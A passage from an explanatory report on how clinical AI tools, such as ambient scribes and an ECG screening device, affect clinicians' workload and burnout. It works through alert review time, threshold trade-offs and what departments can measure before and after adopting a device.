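The same review found mixed results for decision support. When a children's emergency department introduced AI sepsis alerts, staff scores on the NASA index rose from 43 to 57, meaning the work felt more demanding. In a simulation, a guide for treating children roughly halved mental demand. The difference may be because alerts interrupt clinicians, whereas clinicians open a guide when they want help. The review includes too few studies of either kind to test this explanation.

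### AI scribes

The best evidence on burnout comes from AI scribes, most of which are not regulated devices because they only draft notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomised 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes (DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual way of working.

Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX made no significant difference to note time, but its users reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion than the control group. Their answers may partly reflect enthusiasm, since everyone knew who had a scribe. Nabla's users reported similar improvements, but the confidence intervals just included zero. Gong and colleagues call the reduction in task load significant for both scribes, which overstates the result for Nabla because its interval ran from −63.8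 to +0.4 on a 400-point scale.

The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. More frequent use might save more time, unless the physicians had already chosen the visits best suited to the scribe. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so somebody has to read the drafts carefully.

In the other main trial, 66 clinicians started using a scribe called Abridge at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. Gong and colleagues report that a combined score for work exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day (0.36 hours), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

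The most striking reductions in burnout come from weaker studies. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, and the clinicians were volunteers keen to adopt the technology early. Gong and colleagues combined it with two similar studies and found the odds of burnout roughly halved. But their prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect at a new site, ran from a 94% reduction in the odds to almost a fourfold increase.

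These results do not transfer to diagnostic devices. A scribe drafts a note that the clinician would otherwise write, and the clinician can check it against the conversation they just had. The ECG device produces a result that nobody had to produce before, and clinicians usually cannot check it by looking at the tracing.

### What alerts cost

In the clinic with 2% prevalence, the ECG device flags about 183 of every 1,000 patients, and about 167 of those flags are false. Suppose a clinician spends five minutes on each flag, looking through the record for an earlier echocardiogram and deciding what to do.

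Total review time = 183 × 5 minutes = 915 minutes, or about 15 hours

Time on false alarms = 167 × 5 minutes = 835 minutes, or about 14 hours

Break-even saving = 915 minutes ÷ 1,000 patients = about 55 seconds per patient

The device therefore has to save about 55 seconds elsewhere for every patient tested, flagged or not, to break even on time. An additional screening test is unlikely to save that time, because nobody was looking for Disease X in these tracings before. By contrast, AI reduced work in the MASAI trial because it replaced a second reading.

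A device that adds to clinicians' workload can still be worth using. The clinic spends about 55 minutes on review for each of the 17 patients whose disease the device detects, which could be a good use of time if treatment helps them. In the clinic with 20% prevalence, total review time is longer, about 25 hours, but this is only nine minutes for each patient detected.

The threshold changes these costs considerably. This table uses the three thresholds from the earlier example, again for 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence.

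| Threshold | Flags | Review time | Break-even saving per patient | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 362 | 30 hours | 109 seconds | 1 |
| As tested | 183 | 15 hours | 55 seconds | 3 |
| High | 61 | 5 hours | 18 seconds | 8 |

Compared with the tested threshold, the low threshold requires nearly seven more hours of review for each additional patient found, while the high threshold saves about two hours for each additional patient missed.

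This doesn't include the echocardiograms. If all 183 flagged patients had a 45-minute scan, the scans would take 137 hours, about nine times as long as the review, so counting only the clinic's own time would leave out most of the work.

Workload also depends on when clinicians review flags. They can concentrate on the flags if they review them in one weekly session, but if each flag triggers a pop-up, they lose extra time returning to their other work.

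### The cost of checking every output

A clinician with five minutes to handle a flag doesn't have time to read a model card. The clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted a short summary with more detail available underneath, and the ECG device's display could work the same way. The top layer might say, "Disease X likely. In this clinic, about 9 in 10 flags are false. Consider an echocardiogram." One click could open the exclusions and the table of probabilities, and another the full instructions. Any warning that would change the decision, such as one about pacemakers, should be in the top layer. The case for layered displays rests on what clinicians say they prefer, so a hospital should test whether its own version saves time.

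Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a device's errors. Gong and colleagues call the effort of checking AI output "verification burden". They connect it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument that automating a task often leaves a person to monitor the machine, and that people are poor at watching for rare errors over long periods. None of the 21 studies they reviewed measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

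Checking a tool's output can easily use up the time the tool saves. Suppose an AI scribe saves a clinician 22 minutes a day, as in the Abridge trial, and the clinician sees 20 patients a day. A new rule requiring one more minute of checking per note would take up 20 of those minutes. The clinician would either lose nearly all the saved time or check less carefully than the hospital assumes.

A duty to verify everything also affects who gets the blame. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* that clinicians who act as the final checkpoint may become "liability sinks", held responsible for harm that began with other people's decisions about the system. Their project put NHS clinicians through mock consultations with simulated AI tools and actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. The researchers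 consider the "off" switch the greatest threat to AI in healthcare, because frontline clinicians may refuse to use tools they find burdensome.

If a hospital relies on clinicians' checks for safety, it should put time for those checks in the rota and ask only for checks that can find errors. A clinician can compare a scribe's draft with the consultation and should read the whole draft before signing. But rereading every ECG that the device did not flag would find few missed cases of Disease X. Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients, as in routine monitoring, would be a better use of the time.

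Documentation needs similar limits. For an obvious false alarm, choosing "recent normal echocardiogram" from a menu is enough.

### What to measure before and after adoption

A department needs to collect figures before it adopts a device, because staff may not remember accurately how long the work used to take. For the ECG device, the clinical lead could collect the measures below for three months before adoption and at least six months afterwards, with the measures of flags collected only after adoption. Comparing the results with those from a similar clinic without the device would help to separate its effects from those of a busy winter or a staff shortage.

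| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Minutes per flag, and flags still waiting at the end of each week | Whether the clinic can keep up |
| Echocardiograms requested, and the wait for one | Work passed to another department |
| Hours worked, including evening use of the record system | Whether time saved on a task shortens the day |
| Patients booked per session | Whether managers have raised targets |
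| Scores for mental effort and work exhaustion | Whether the work feels more manageable |
| New diagnoses, and changes in treatment | What patients gain from the additional work |

The lead should also count the hours clinicians spend choosing and testing the device. People interviewed by Goerss and colleagues said implementation commonly took many months and could take more than a year. One radiologist sometimes felt that a new application was not worth trying because it would cost too much and waste working time.

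A small department cannot learn much from its burnout rate. If 8 of 20 clinicians are burned out, the rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%, so a change of a few people could easily be due to chance. Average exhaustion scores are more informative because the burnout rate reduces each clinician's answers to yes or no. The survey should be anonymous, and the department lead should check how many people did not reply, because the most exhausted may be among them.

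The department should decide in advance which results would prompt a change. Suppose the clinic with 2% prevalence tests 1,000 patients a month, and its doctors have eight hours a month to review flags. Reviewing the device's flags takes about 15 hours, so a backlog builds up.

The clinic could switch to the high threshold, which would cut review time to five hours but miss about eight of the 20 patients with the disease instead of three. This is reasonable if the labelling allows it and a missed patient would be no worse off than without the device. The clinic would then have to update the summary page and the monthly monitoring limits.

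The clinic could also reassign part of the work to a technician, who might spend two minutes on each flag looking for a recent echocardiogram and gathering the relevant history. This would take about six hours a month. If the technician could settle a quarter of the flags under rules the doctors had agreed, and the doctors then needed only three minutes for each of the others, the doctors' share would fall to about seven hours a month. The technician needs protected time too, or the clinic will only move the overload to someone else.

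If neither change clears the backlog, the clinic should withdraw the device, because an unread flag helps nobody and may delay care if staff assume someone has dealt with it. Withdrawal also makes sense if the device has neither saved time nor improved care by the end of the trial. Parikh and Lexa similarly advise radiology leaders to measure burnout in their own departments and to drop or replace AI systems that add no value.

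If higher exhaustion scores are the only concern, a hospital should investigate before withdrawing a device. If the device is finding patients who need treatment, the hospital should first check staffing and whether it has raised targets, because removing the device would harm those patients and might not make the work easier.
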